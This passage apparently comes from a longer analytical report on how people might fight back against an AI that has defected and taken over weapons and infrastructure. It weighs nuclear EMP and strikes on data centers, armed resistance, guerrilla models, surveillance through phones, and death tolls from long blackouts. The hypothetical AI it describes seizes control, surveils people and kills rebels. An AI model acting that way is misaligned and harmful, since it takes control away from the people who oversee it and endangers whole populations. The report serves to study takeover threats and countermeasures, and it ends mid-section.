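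Vermeer still worries that other countries would mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war. An American HEMP attack on the rest of the world would cripple its infrastructure, and without a prior agreement it would look exactly like a first strike. Even allies with nuclear weapons might respond.

Pry, by contrast, writes that Russia, China, North Korea and Iran do not appear to regard a HEMP attack as nuclear warfare, because it harms electronics rather than people. If he were right, a country might tolerate one without launching its own missiles. But he bases the claim on military writings about using HEMP against the United States, and a government that plans to do this to an enemy might not tolerate it at home. One Russian article he reprints describes an enhanced version as a first-strike weapon designed to disable an enemy's command system and land-based missiles. A general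 who believed that would have a strong reason to launch before the pulse arrived.

Governments have some ways to explain themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* describes crisis hotlines and advance notices of missile launches, which are meant to prevent an accidental nuclear war. These might be enough for a single explosion that every nuclear power had agreed to. They probably would not be enough for 150, especially if an AI could imitate a president's voice on the phone, or if Russia or China suspected that the story about a rogue AI was an excuse.

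A country that used HEMP only over its own territory would run less risk, because it would not be asking other countries to accept the destruction of their grids on trust. Other governments would still see missiles rising and would need to be told where they were going, and the weaker parts of the pulse would cross borders.

Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all his conditions could be met, especially on a global scale, and concludes that HEMP may not be a viable way to counter a rogue AI. If people know the targets, he prefers cutting power to a group of data centers or a region. He appears to be right as long as people can reach the power supply. His paper doesn't cover the case in which people know exactly where the AI is but its weapons keep them away.

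### Striking data centers directly

In that case, a government might consider a nuclear strike on the data center. The damage would be certain and mostly local, whereas a HEMP does uncertain damage across a region. Vermeer excluded physical strikes on computing and power facilities from his study because they would be hard to scale up worldwide.

The control test has the same result for a direct nuclear strike as for HEMP, since both need the same crews and missiles. People who still controlled conventional missiles and aircraft would not need nuclear weapons against an ordinary data center, since drones were enough for Iran. Nuclear weapons would mainly help if the AI's air defenses could stop most of a conventional attack, if the site was deep underground, or if it consisted of many buildings spread over several kilometers.

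The large nuclear powers have more than enough weapons to destroy every data center on Epoch AI's list. But like conventional bombing, this would miss the AI's other copies, so people would use their most dangerous weapons and gain only time.

The harm to people depends heavily on location. An explosion near a city could kill a very large number of people, and one at or near the ground would also spread radioactive fallout downwind. A direct strike on a remote site might well kill fewer people than a HEMP over the same place, because most of the region's power grid would keep working. This is another argument for building large AI data centers far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise.

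Smaller weapons would reduce the harm further. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon plans to revise its guidance on nuclear use to emphasize tactical weapons and limited options. The change is meant for wars between countries, but it could leave a president with more choices than a large strategic warhead.

Striking a data center in another nuclear-armed country without that country's consent would be dangerous whatever warhead was used. Its government might not believe that an AI had taken over the site, might be allied with the AI, or might rely on the same computers for its own defense. A strike at home, with warning to other governments, would be much less likely to start a war. But it would require a president to use nuclear weapons on the country's own soil, relying on advisers whose information might come from the AI.

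## Older weapons, unconnected weapons and armed resistance

Unconnected weapons, which work without any data network, are the weapons people would be most certain to still have after a defection. A nuclear strike depends on one leader's order and a few crews, but a rifle depends only on the person holding it, and it has no signal for an AI to jam or digital keys to revoke. American civilians alone own roughly 400 million guns. It is much less certain that people armed this way could defeat an AI-operated force.

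### What works without a network

A crew can aim a towed howitzer from the 1960s with an optical sight, a map and printed firing tables, as long as someone who can see the target tells them where the shells land. A field telephone is enough for that. The engines of trucks and tanks from that period have no computers, so nobody can disable them through a software update.

Air defense is harder. Ukrainian crews on pickup trucks shoot down Shahed drones with machine guns, a few of which were designed before the First World War. But the crews know where to wait because radars and microphones around the country feed a shared map. Without that map they would need spotters and luck, since a Shahed flying at 180 kilometers an hour stays within a machine gun's range for less than a minute.

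Some unconnected weapons are new, such as the fiber-optic drone flown by a human pilot. It would probably be more useful against an AI-operated force than any older weapon in the table, because it can hit a moving vehicle many kilometers away. However, someone would have to check its chips and flight software for the kind of subversion that Shulman describes.

| Weapon | What does the work of the network | What it would probably run short of |
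|---|---|---|
| Rifle or machine gun | The shooter's eyes | Ammunition |
| Older towed howitzer | Map, optical sight, firing tables, an observer | Shells |
| Older truck or tank | Driver and crew | Fuel and spare parts |
| Manually aimed anti-aircraft gun | Spotters and searchlights | Trained crews, and enough guns to cover a city |
| Fiber-optic drone with a human pilot | The cable | Imported motors, batteries and chips |

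The right-hand column matters more the longer a war lasts. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States was making about 14,000 large artillery shells a month, which Ukraine's gunners could fire in a few days. Rifles use less metal, but 10,000 people who each fire 100 rounds a day still need 30 million rounds a month. A workshop can slowly load cartridges by hand, but the propellant comes from chemical plants, which an AI might be running by then. Fuel is also a problem because tanks and trucks burn the same diesel that hospitals would need in a blackout.

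Stored equipment decays too. Since 2022 Russia has taken thousands of Soviet tanks out of storage, some of a type that entered service in the 1950s. They were used in combat, so a decades-old reserve has some value. But many had stood outdoors for years, and factories had to replace engines, sights and wiring first. If the AI controlled a country's repair plants, people would have to do that work in garages.

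### Skills and stocks that countries have kept

Some armed forces have brought back a manual skill after dropping it. The US Navy's reserve officer program stopped teaching celestial navigation, which finds a ship's position from the stars, in 2000, and the Naval Academy stopped in 2006. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the Chief of Naval Operations ordered it back into the curriculum, and that the class of 2017 would be the first in many years to graduate with a basic knowledge of it. The academy also teaches midshipmen how jamming and cyberattacks can affect electronic navigation, though Arneson notes that ordinary faults are a more likely cause of failure. An officer who helped run the academy's navigation department told a reporter quoted by ExecutiveGov that the Navy had dropped celestial navigation because computers are great, but "the problem is there's no backup."

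Training in celestial navigation as a backup is limited. Midshipmen got three hours of class time, with homework and tests, although nearly 600 of them a year also practiced at sea during summer training. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Instill Fundamentals Seamanship and Navigation* says that most large Coast Guard ships, which are supposed to keep up the skill, give their sextants more attention during annual property inventories than on watch. Someone who last used a sextant in a classroom could probably get a ship across an ocean, slowly, but would be much less likely to bring it to the right place at the right time for a battle.

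People retain skills better when they use them in their ordinary work. *It's in the stars for marine operations instructors, students* (Bridgwater, 2011) describes map navigation as a requirement in the Army's leadership schools, so soldiers return to it each time they move up. The Navy also trains senior enlisted sailors as assistant navigators, whom the U.S. Department of War calls "vital, forceful backup" on smaller ships, where the navigator is often a junior officer. These assistants back up a person rather than a computer, but having two people aboard who can navigate makes it more likely that at least one can do it without a screen.

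The countries best prepared for armed resistance are small ones with large neighbors. Finland trains most of its young men as conscripts and has a reserve of nearly 900,000 in a population of 5.6 million. In 2015 it sent all its reservists letters that included their wartime roles. Reservists who already have their roles on paper can report for duty even if the call-up system fails. Sweden's total-defense law requires everyone from 16 to 70 to help in wartime. In 2024 its civil defense agency mailed every household a booklet warning that any claim that the country has given up is false. The agency was thinking of Russian disinformation, but the warning would work just as well against an AI that could imitate the prime minister.

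Swiss soldiers can keep their service rifles at home, which passes the control test about as well as any arrangement yet devised. Since 2007, the government has not let most of them keep the ammunition there, for good reasons, mainly to prevent suicides and domestic killings. The rifles are therefore in many thousands of homes while the ammunition is in depots, so an AI that controlled the depots could withhold the ammunition and would not need to collect the rifles.

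None of these systems was built for an army that turns on its own country. Finland's reservists would report to the Finnish army and draw weapons from its stores. If that army were AI-operated and had defected, they would have nowhere to report, but Finland would still have a large body of trained people, which most countries could not produce.

### How numbers trade against quality

In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple way to calculate how many weak fighters equal one strong one. Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, sets out his model of aimed fire, in which everyone on each side can see and shoot at the enemy. Suppose that P people fight M machines, that each person destroys machines at a rate p, and that each machine kills people at a rate m. Then:

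- machines lost per hour = p × P
- people lost per hour = m × M

As one side shrinks, it does less damage, so the other side keeps more of its strength and does more damage. Dividing the first equation by the second and adding up the losses shows that pP² − mM² stays the same throughout the battle. The side with the larger value of effectiveness times numbers squared therefore wins, a result known as the square law.

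If 10,000 people fight 1,000 machines, the squares of their numbers are 100 million and one million, so the two sides are evenly matched if each machine is 100 times as effective as a person. A machine could reach that figure by killing ten times as fast and being ten times as hard to destroy.

An AI with a factory can win more easily by building more machines than by improving them. If it builds another 1,000, each needs to be only 25 times as effective. The factory can also replace lost machines during the fighting, while raising a person to fighting age takes about 18 years.

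In the model, people also do worse if they spread out. Suppose that the 10,000 attack in ten groups of 1,000, one after another, and that all the machines meet each group. If each machine is 100 times as effective as a person, the machines would lose about five in each fight and have 949 left at the end. If the same people attacked together, they would destroy all 1,000 machines, but they would all die too. But 10,000 people can gather in one place only if they can communicate, and a gathering that size is easy to see from the air.

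An advantage of 100 times may be realistic. Shulman told Patel that when American and Iraqi tanks and planes met in the two Iraq wars, the Iraqis lost something like 100 for every American loss, largely because American weapons hit their targets. The square law can convert this ratio of losses into a ratio of effectiveness. If 1,000 machines killed all 10,000 people and lost 100 of their own, each machine would be about 530 times as effective as a person. If an AI-operated force outclassed people with rifles as badly as the Americans outclassed Iraq's army, an open battle would be hopeless for the people even if they outnumbered the machines ten to one.

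These figures show how the quantities relate and are not a forecast. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests of the equations against data from real land battles, including Kursk and the Ardennes, and reports that none could establish the square law. An earlier analyst fit the law to the battle of Iwo Jima, but one good fit is weak support given the other results. Soldiers hide, retreat and surrender, and commanders rarely get all their weapons within range at once. Machines might follow the equations more closely than soldiers do, since they don't panic, but nobody has tested that.

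### Fighters whom the machines cannot see

Guerrillas break the assumption that everyone can see everyone. In *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962), Seymour Deitchman showed how an attacking guerrilla force could beat regulars who had more people and better weapons overall. The guerrillas choose their targets and aim, while the regulars fire into the area where they think the guerrillas are. As guerrillas die, fewer targets remain in that area and more of the fire is wasted. In the notation above:

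- machines lost per hour = p × P
- people lost per hour = m × M × (people still fighting ÷ people at the start)

By the same equations, hiding means each machine has to be 200 times as effective as a person instead of 100. That is a useful advantage, but a small one compared with those an AI might have.

Deitchman's version probably understates the value of hiding in a city. It assumes that the machines start at their full killing rate and that fighters become harder to hit only as their numbers fall. Kress describes another model in which guerrillas mix with civilians, so the chance that a blind shot hits a guerrilla equals the guerrillas' share of the population. Both models can account for surveillance by including the share of fighters the machines can locate. The table gives the break-even point for 10,000 people against 1,000 machines. The middle column uses Kress's formula, and the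 right-hand column applies his civilian model to a city of one million, a calculation he did not make.

| Share of fighters the machines can locate | Times as effective each machine must be, Deitchman's version | The same, if the fighters hide among a million people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20,000 |
| 1% | 193 | 6,200 |
| 10% | 165 | 940 |
| 50% | 123 | 200 |
| All | 100 | 100 |

In the right-hand column, surveillance matters far more than firepower. An AI that went from locating nobody to locating one fighter in ten could win with machines about a twentieth as good. If people could hide nearly all their fighters from it, even superb weapons would not be enough for it to win.

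An AI that could not tell fighters from bystanders could kill both, and it would have to kill about half the city to kill half the fighters. Human armies have sometimes come close to this, but according to Kress, civilian deaths produce recruits for the guerrillas, which gives armies a reason to hold back. That reason is weaker for an AI that does not need the civilians alive. Patel told Shulman that a conqueror usually spares a population because its people are much of what makes the territory worth having. An AI that needed human workers would have the same motive until it became self-sufficient.

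Popular support looks like humanity's main advantage, since hardly anyone would want the AI to win. *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress, 2011) models a revolt in which each side takes and holds populated areas and fights better where the locals favor it. In the model, the initial size of the two forces does not affect who wins. The outcome depends on how the population divides and how well each side fights in friendly and hostile places. If 95% of people opposed the AI, it could win only if it were more than 19 times as good at seizing hostile areas as the people were at freeing them.

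However, the model assumes that both sides get their recruits, intelligence and most of their supplies from the population, which would not be true of a force whose soldiers are made in a factory. An extension of the model fits this case better. In it, one side has outside help from an air force that suffers almost no losses, as the Libyan rebels had from NATO in 2011. The side being bombed can then achieve a stalemate at best, and it loses if the air force is strong enough, however few supporters its enemy has. An AI with drones that people could not shoot down in large numbers would be in NATO's position. People might also get outside help if some countries had kept control of their armies.

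Marvin Schaffer of RAND, who extended Deitchman's equations, warned that such models cannot predict how an insurgency will end. He offered his own as a check on casualty claims (Schaffer 1968). The record of real insurgencies is a better guide to how one will end.

### The Taliban and the Viet Cong

Patel made the hopeful case in 2023 when he asked Shulman whether the Taliban and the Viet Cong had shown that better technology need not decide a war. The Taliban fought with rifles five or six decades old and the Viet Cong came from a very poor society, yet both outlasted the United States.

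Shulman replied that American technology performed as expected in both wars, since it could destroy any fixed position and kill anywhere. The Americans failed to suppress person-to-person violence while observing ethical and legal limits and caring about their reputation. He thinks an AI would be overwhelmingly strong at suppressing such violence because it could have software watch and listen through billions of smartphones. He mentioned a scenario from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* in which people have to carry a device that can kill them by remote control. The AI would kill a rebel carrying one as soon as it detected the rebellion, and it would use satellites and other sensors to find anyone without one. Shulman concluded that nobody could lead a resistance as John Connor does in the *Terminator* films, and that people would have to stop a takeover much earlier.

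He was describing an AI that already controls the territory and the sky, after the government has surrendered. His argument has two parts, and the evidence on each is different.

#### Restraint

At first sight, the broad record supports Patel. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) covers 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. Great powers defeated the insurgents in 81% of cases before the First World War but in only 40% afterward, and for other states the figure fell from 80% to 33%. A government that made some concessions to end the war did not count as a winner, but modern insurgents have still clearly done well against much stronger armies.

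Insurgents seldom won by destroying the armies they fought. Lyall and Wilson point out that a government can win nearly every battle and still lose the war if the insurgents outlast it or turn its own public against the fighting, as Algeria's independence movement did in France. An AI would have no voters and no home country to withdraw to. This is a more serious problem for Patel's examples than restraint is, because it removes the usual way insurgents win.

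Restraint explains less than Shulman suggests. The Soviet Union showed very little restraint in Afghanistan, in a war that killed perhaps a million civilians, and Lyall and Wilson count the war as a Soviet defeat. Army Times' *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021), an excerpt from a book on counterinsurgency, argues, by contrast, that coercion that does great human and moral harm has been part of how governments defeat insurgencies. Both can be true if brutality works only for an army that knows whom to threaten. The Afghan resistance also had foreign weapons and a refuge across the border, and Lyall and Wilson find that outside support for insurgents is associated with government defeats.

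#### Surveillance

Lyall and Wilson attribute the decline to mechanization. Nineteenth-century armies took food and fodder from the places where they fought, so soldiers dealt with local people every day and learned who was who. Mechanized armies bring their own supplies and travel in vehicles, so they learn much less, a problem the paper calls "information starvation." These armies then punish the wrong people and create new insurgents.

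An AI-operated force would be about as mechanized as a force can get, so if the explanation carried over, it would be very bad at counterinsurgency. The obvious objection is Shulman's point about phones. An AI that could listen to a village through its phones would not need soldiers to buy bread there to learn what villagers know.

Phones have helped governments find insurgents. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, compared attacks around Iraqi cellphone towers before and after the phone company switched them on, from 2004 to 2009. Towers that brought coverage to a new area cut insurgent violence there by about 40% of its average level, while towers that only added capacity did not have the same effect. Violence fell even though the insurgents used phones to coordinate and set off bombs.

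The study could not distinguish between two explanations, which have very different implications for an AI. One is that American forces could track and overhear insurgents through the phone network, which an AI would do far better. The other is that phones let neighbors report bomb-makers in private. Few people would volunteer tips to an AI that had overthrown their government, though some would for money or out of fear. Shulman notes that most of the fighters who overthrew the Aztec empire were local enemies of the Aztecs, not Spaniards, and he expects human factions to do much of an AI's work.

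Insurgents have disagreed about whether phone networks help them. Those in Iraq attacked water and electricity networks but spared the phone network, and threatened companies that were slow to extend it. In Afghanistan, the Taliban made companies switch off their towers at night to stop villagers from calling in tips. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, explain the contrast by noting that phones help rebels organize but also help their opponents find them. Against an AI that could monitor every call, the Taliban's policy seems wiser.

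The American drone campaign in Pakistan is the closest thing to a test of armed machines that watch from above. *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, by Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore, links it to 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks a month in an area that had about 21 a month the year before. The strikes killed too few people to explain the drop. Fear had a larger effect, because insurgents who expected a strike stopped moving around and talking to each other, and began to suspect their comrades of spying. Mir, in *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, adds that fighters deserted under the stress and that he did not find large numbers of angry recruits replacing them. *The Impact of U.S. Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* also found that the strikes reduced terrorism, though not over the long term.

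The success of the US campaign against militants in Waziristan is bad news for anyone planning to resist an AI, and they would have more to fear than those militants did. According to Mir, though, the campaign worked because the United States knew the civilian population in detail and could act on intelligence before it was out of date. Pakistani intelligence supplied much of that knowledge. In Yemen, the Americans lacked sustained aerial surveillance and a capable local partner, and did worse. Mir also doubted that strikes could stabilize Afghanistan, because the government there was too weak to take control of the ground, and the Taliban took the country in 2021. To hold territory, an AI would need large numbers of ground robots or human collaborators.

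#### Whether the phones would still work

Both of Mir's conditions depend on sensors and connections that people might have just cut off. Most cell towers have a few hours of battery power, and some have generators. Most phones die within a day or two without charging. A working phone with no signal can record but cannot send anything until it reconnects.

Moving the recordings would be harder for the AI than processing them. Under Karnofsky's assumptions, an AI that lost 99% of its compute could still run three million copies of itself, or one for every 113 Americans. But sound from one phone takes around 16 kilobits per second, so a slow satellite link of 100 kilobits per second could carry the sound from about six phones, or the text from about 800 if the phones transcribed speech first. Either way, an AI reduced to such links could not listen to a whole country, though it could follow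 people it already suspected.

Drones and satellites would still be able to watch people, but satellites pass over or look from far away, and they cannot see indoors. Watching 10,000 houses with small scout drones would take nearly a million flights a day, at 96 flights per house. Bigger drones stay up much longer, but no country has nearly enough of them to replace the phones. Finding people in the open is easier. According to a UN panel cited in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), autonomous drones tracked and attacked retreating forces in Libya. People who had to hide would therefore do better indoors and in cities, as Pakistan's militants found. *The drawbacks of drones* reports that strikes pushed them into urban areas, where they turned to attacking civilians. Resisters who moved into a city would endanger everyone living there.

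Shulman is probably right about an AI that holds a working country, with its power and phone networks running. His argument is much weaker for an AI that people have cut off. An AI that defects late is more likely to hold a working country, because it would control the networks and keep them on.

### Holding places and retaking them

Guerrilla war against a self-sufficient AI would fail the reach test on almost any reading of this evidence. Insurgents win by inflicting losses until an enemy with other priorities gives up, and losses that a factory can replace would not be enough to make the AI stop fighting. Armed people could do more by supporting the other options, for example by protecting the crew that disconnects a data center or by keeping a fuel depot under human control.

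Kress gives a version of Lanchester's equations for attackers who have to come through a narrow approach. Every defender can fire at the front of the column, but only the front of the column can fire back. If both sides are equally effective, 100 defenders are a match for about 5,000 attackers. The result changes if the attackers can fly over the approach, as many of an AI's machines could, so it is most reliable when the machines are defending. If people gave up a data center to 100 armed robots, each ten times as effective as a person, they might need 50,000 people to retake it through the front gate.

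It would therefore be far better for people to be inside these sites already. On the first day of an early defection, people would still be working at the depots, power stations, workshops and data centers, and a few dozen guards with rifles and a clear order could hold many of them. The guards would only have to outlast the fuel and batteries of the AI's army, not defeat it, but they would need enough food and ammunition to do so. By the time of a late defection, few people would be working at these sites, so armed people would first have to capture them by assault.

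## What the destruction would do to people

After a defection, people who still held a power station could shut it down to stop the AI, but often they could not then use it to keep a hospital running. Most options that affect more than a single building would also take away electricity or communications that people need. To apply the relative harm test to these options, a government would need to estimate roughly how many people they would kill. The evidence for such estimates is fairly good for a blackout of a few days but poor for one that lasts a year.

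### How a long blackout unfolds

In a big city, a power failure first affects people on the upper floors. When New York lost power in August 2003, elevators and refrigerators stopped, as did the pumps that supply water in buildings with more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* counts 800 elevator rescues. Gas stations without generators cannot pump fuel from their underground tanks. Shops cannot take cards, so people can buy only what they have cash for. Food in a closed refrigerator stays safe for only about four hours.

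People who rely on electric medical equipment at home are in danger as soon as the batteries run out. In New York, 7.6% of households include such a person, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. Others die of carbon monoxide poisoning from using a generator or grill indoors. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* also mentions slower ambulances, closed pharmacies and the strain of walking when elevators and subways have stopped.

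By the second day, many towns would have run out of stored water. Many cities also pump sewage uphill to treatment plants. When the pumps stop, it backs up into low-lying homes or overflows into rivers, and people with dry taps may then drink from those rivers. Hospitals would start to run out of diesel between the first and fourth days. The German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment studied such a blackout in 2011 and concluded that after only a few days the authorities could no longer guarantee people vital supplies.

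Within two weeks, many people who depend on regular medical treatment would be dying. More than 500,000 Americans are on dialysis, usually three times a week, and each session uses over 100 liters of purified water. Most patients who stop dialysis die within a week or two. Unless clinics got power and clean water, a nationwide blackout would kill about half a million people in its first month from kidney failure alone.

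Food would run short over the same weeks. Supermarkets hold a few days' stock and rely on trucks for more. In 2008, the EMP Commission, which Congress had set up to study electromagnetic pulse, warned that a blackout could destroy most of a region's 30-day supply of perishable food, according to The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*. Chickens in closed barns can suffocate within hours of the fans stopping, and dairy farmers cannot milk large herds by hand.

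After a year without power, stored food and spare parts would be running out, and farmers would have missed at least one normal planting or harvest. No modern country has gone through a blackout that long, so every estimate of its effects is an extrapolation.

### What four real blackouts did

Official death counts after a blackout are usually too low, because a death certificate may list a heart attack but not the ambulance's late arrival. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, the number of deaths above what they would have expected without the disaster.

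#### Spain and Portugal, 2025

The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025, lasted about ten hours in mild weather. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that 167 more people than expected died in Spain on that day and the next two, an increase of 2.4%, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. The confirmed death toll was seven. Women aged 85 and over accounted for most of the excess. The expected number of deaths came from a model trained on deaths from 2010 to 2024, which allowed for temperature, holidays and COVID-19.

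They detected no excess in Portugal. At Spain's rate, a country of Portugal's size would have only about 37 extra deaths, too few for the method to detect, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. A bigger reason to doubt the Spanish finding is that the excess was no longer detectable over the whole week. Some of the people who died may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway.

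Researchers who work with Spain's official monitoring system are more cautious. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) estimated 147 excess deaths over the same three days, with a range that included zero, and noted that similar excesses had appeared in earlier years without a blackout. The blackout also interrupted the reporting of deaths for a few days, so a government that had cut the power on purpose would have struggled to tell how many people were dying as a result.

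#### New York, 2003

The evidence from New York is clearer. In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell compared deaths during the two-day blackout with a model of the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005 and found about 90 more than expected. Accidental deaths more than doubled, and deaths from other causes rose by 25%. The risk of death stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August, so the blackout had not merely hastened deaths that would have happened within a few days anyway.

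Not every blackout raises mortality much. The study that mentions New York's elevator rescues was mainly about an outage in the Tokyo area, and it found little effect on deaths there.

#### Texas, 2021

In February 2021, a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas power grid. *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand* reports that about 12 million people lost power over five days and that water systems broke down. The state counted 246 deaths, using death certificates, reports from officials and informal reports that it checked (Svitek, 2022). Hypothermia killed 161 of them, and 125 of those were 60 or older (Insurance Journal, 2022). Another 25 died after an existing illness got worse, for example because they lost dialysis or oxygen, and 19 died of carbon monoxide poisoning.

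BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated a much higher toll of about 702 excess deaths in Texas in a single week, with a range of 426 to 978. It excluded deaths from COVID-19 and compared the rest with the number expected from deaths in 2015 to 2019. Deaths from cardiovascular disease had risen sharply. Neither count can separate the effects of the blackout from those of the cold, since most people would have survived the storm with heating or a blackout in mild weather.

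Studies of nursing homes give a better estimate of the effect of losing power, because they compare homes that went through the same storm. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that after Hurricane Irma hit Florida in 2017, residents of homes that lost power were about 25% more likely to die within a week and about 10% more likely within a month. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* found a small increase in mortality in Texas homes that lost power or water.

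#### Puerto Rico, 2017

Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's grid on September 20, 2017. Crews needed more than 200 days to restore power to most residents, and only 9 of 68 hospitals had it back after a month, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. The hurricane's aftermath is the best evidence on long blackouts in a modern society, although it also reflects damage from wind and floods.

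The government's first official count of deaths from Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico was 64. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households and estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017. But it extrapolated from only 38 deaths, so the range was 793 to 8,498. The survey is more informative about living conditions. Households went an average of 84 days without electricity and 68 without water. Relatives attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care.

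*Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018) used death registrations instead, which give a much narrower range, and estimated 2,975 excess deaths through February 2018. That estimate accounts for people who had left the island. A smaller population should have fewer deaths, so more of the recorded deaths count as excess. Without that adjustment, the estimate falls to 1,191. *New study shows higher death toll among Puerto Ricans following Hurricane Maria* (Bettam, 2022) reports that researchers would add 514 deaths on the US mainland among those who had left.

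*Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) compared causes of death with those a year earlier. The risk of dying from sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, rose by 43%, from Alzheimer's disease by 23% and from cardiovascular disease by 18%. Cancer deaths hardly changed. Most of the people who died had illnesses that ordinary care keeps under control.

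#### A common rate

The four cases look more similar when each estimate is divided by the number of people affected and the time they spent without power, as in the last column.

| Blackout | People affected | Time without power | Excess deaths | Deaths per million people per day without power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain 2025 | 45 million | About 10 hours | 167 | 9 |
| New York 2003 | 8 million | About a day | 90 | 11 |
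| Texas 2021 | 12 million | Up to 5 days | 702 | At least 12 |
| Puerto Rico 2017 | 3.3 million | 84 days on average | 2,975 | 11 |

The close agreement is partly luck, because Spain's range is very wide and the storms themselves killed some of the people in Texas and Puerto Rico. Still, about 10 deaths per million people per day is a reasonable summary of how deadly blackouts have been so far. On an ordinary day, about 25 Americans per million die of all causes.

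If all 340 million Americans lost power for a year and died at this rate, about 1.2 million would die. That would be one of the worst disasters in American history, but it would kill less than 0.4% of the population.

### Why those numbers cannot be scaled up

The toll of a national blackout would almost certainly be higher than 1.2 million, because outside help arrived in all four cases. Spain restarted its grid with power from France and Morocco and was meeting 99% of demand by the next morning. New York and Texas could get food, fuel and repair crews from the rest of the United States. Some dialysis centers in Puerto Rico brought in generators and water filtration systems from the mainland, and tens of thousands of people left the island. In a national blackout, help would have to come from abroad, and there might not be enough for 340 million people.

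The death rate would also rise over time as people ran out of stored food, medicine and fuel. At the measured rate of 10 deaths per million per day, a month-long national blackout would kill about 100,000 Americans. That could be far too low, because by the dialysis calculation kidney failure alone could kill five times as many if the clinics stayed closed.

After a defection, even a single region without power might get less help than Puerto Rico did. Neighboring regions would keep their fuel and crews for themselves, and an AI-operated force could attack convoys. But a government that cut the power deliberately could prepare in ways nobody could in 2017, by giving hospitals and waterworks fuel beforehand or leaving selected lines to them running. This would greatly reduce deaths, provided the AI's computers were not on the same lines.

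### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

Pry (2014), in *Electromagnetic Pulse*, told Congress that a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse attack or an extreme solar storm could kill nine out of ten Americans through starvation, disease and the collapse of society. That would be about 306 million people today, or 250 times the estimate based on real blackouts.

James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, repeated the figure to the Senate the next year and credited it to the EMP Commission. Woolsey (2015) calls the danger "existential." Power Magazine quotes him as giving two estimates, one in which two-thirds of Americans die within a year or so and one in which 90% do. He said the commission's 2008 report dealt with them briefly. But the passages that Woolsey, Pry and the commission's chairman, William Graham, quote from that report in The National Interest include a warning that "many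 people may ultimately die" and no percentage.

#### Where the figure came from

The numbers seem to have come from conversations at hearings. In July 2004, Representative Roscoe Bartlett reminded Lowell Wood, a member of the commission, of an earlier exchange. Wood had compared the effects of a pulse to going back a century in technology. Bartlett had objected that such technology could not support the present population, and Wood had replied that the population would shrink until it could. Bartlett then guessed that it might shrink by two-thirds. Wood answered that the country's population in the late 19th century had been almost ten times smaller.

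In March 2005, Wood told a Senate subcommittee that a pulse might kill 90% of Americans. But he gave the commission's own estimate for a blackout of more than a year as tens of millions of deaths, "perhaps a great deal more."

At a hearing in July 2008, Bartlett asked Graham whether the novel *One Second After* was realistic. Bartlett had read an advance copy of the book, by William Forstchen, in which a pulse shuts down the country and 90% of the population is dead a year later. In the novel, only 25,000 people are still alive in New York City (High Frontier, 2016). Graham replied that this was "in the correct range," reasoning that about 30 million people could survive in a basically rural economy. The Pentagon had declined to testify that day because its assessment was not ready, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009).

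Critics have said that the 90% figure came from the novel. Graham, Woolsey and Pry call this a falsehood, and the dates support them, since Wood used the figure three years before Bartlett brought up the book. The figure still has a weak basis, because the people in these exchanges compared today's population with an old one and didn't estimate how many people would die of thirst, infection or hunger, or when.

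The estimated share of people who would die depends on which past year's population is used as the number who could survive. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, 50 million in the early 1880s and 110 million in 1922. If only that many of 330 million people could survive, 90%, 85% or two-thirds would die, respectively. Wood spoke of the 1880s, but his factor of ten fits 1860 better.

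Even in the right year, the technology of the time could have fed more people than the country had. The United States exported large amounts of grain in the 1880s and still had land to settle. Modern people also know about germs and have better seeds. On the other hand, as Wood rightly pointed out, the country no longer has the horses and mules that pulled farm equipment then. The comparison therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit.

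#### Whether the power would stay off

The main scientific opposition came from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies. Its 2019 study of a single high-altitude explosion found that the pulse could black out several states and damage electronics that control the grid. EPRI did not expect a nationwide collapse or the loss of large numbers of transformers, and it thought utilities could recover about as they do from other major blackouts, especially if they protected their electronics first.

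Graham, Woolsey and Pry call this "junk science" from an industry lobby with no expertise on the subject. Power companies do have a financial reason to prefer a reassuring answer, because they might have to pay for protection. But the commission's own tests do not support the most extreme picture, a return to the 1880s. The commission exposed 37 cars to simulated pulses and the engines of only three stopped, which suggests that most cars and trucks would still run.

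EPRI and its critics mainly disagree about how long the power would be off, and EPRI's study does not show that Americans would survive a year without power. The study is also less reassuring about a HEMP attack on an AI, because that might take dozens of explosions and EPRI studied only one.

#### Whether there would be food

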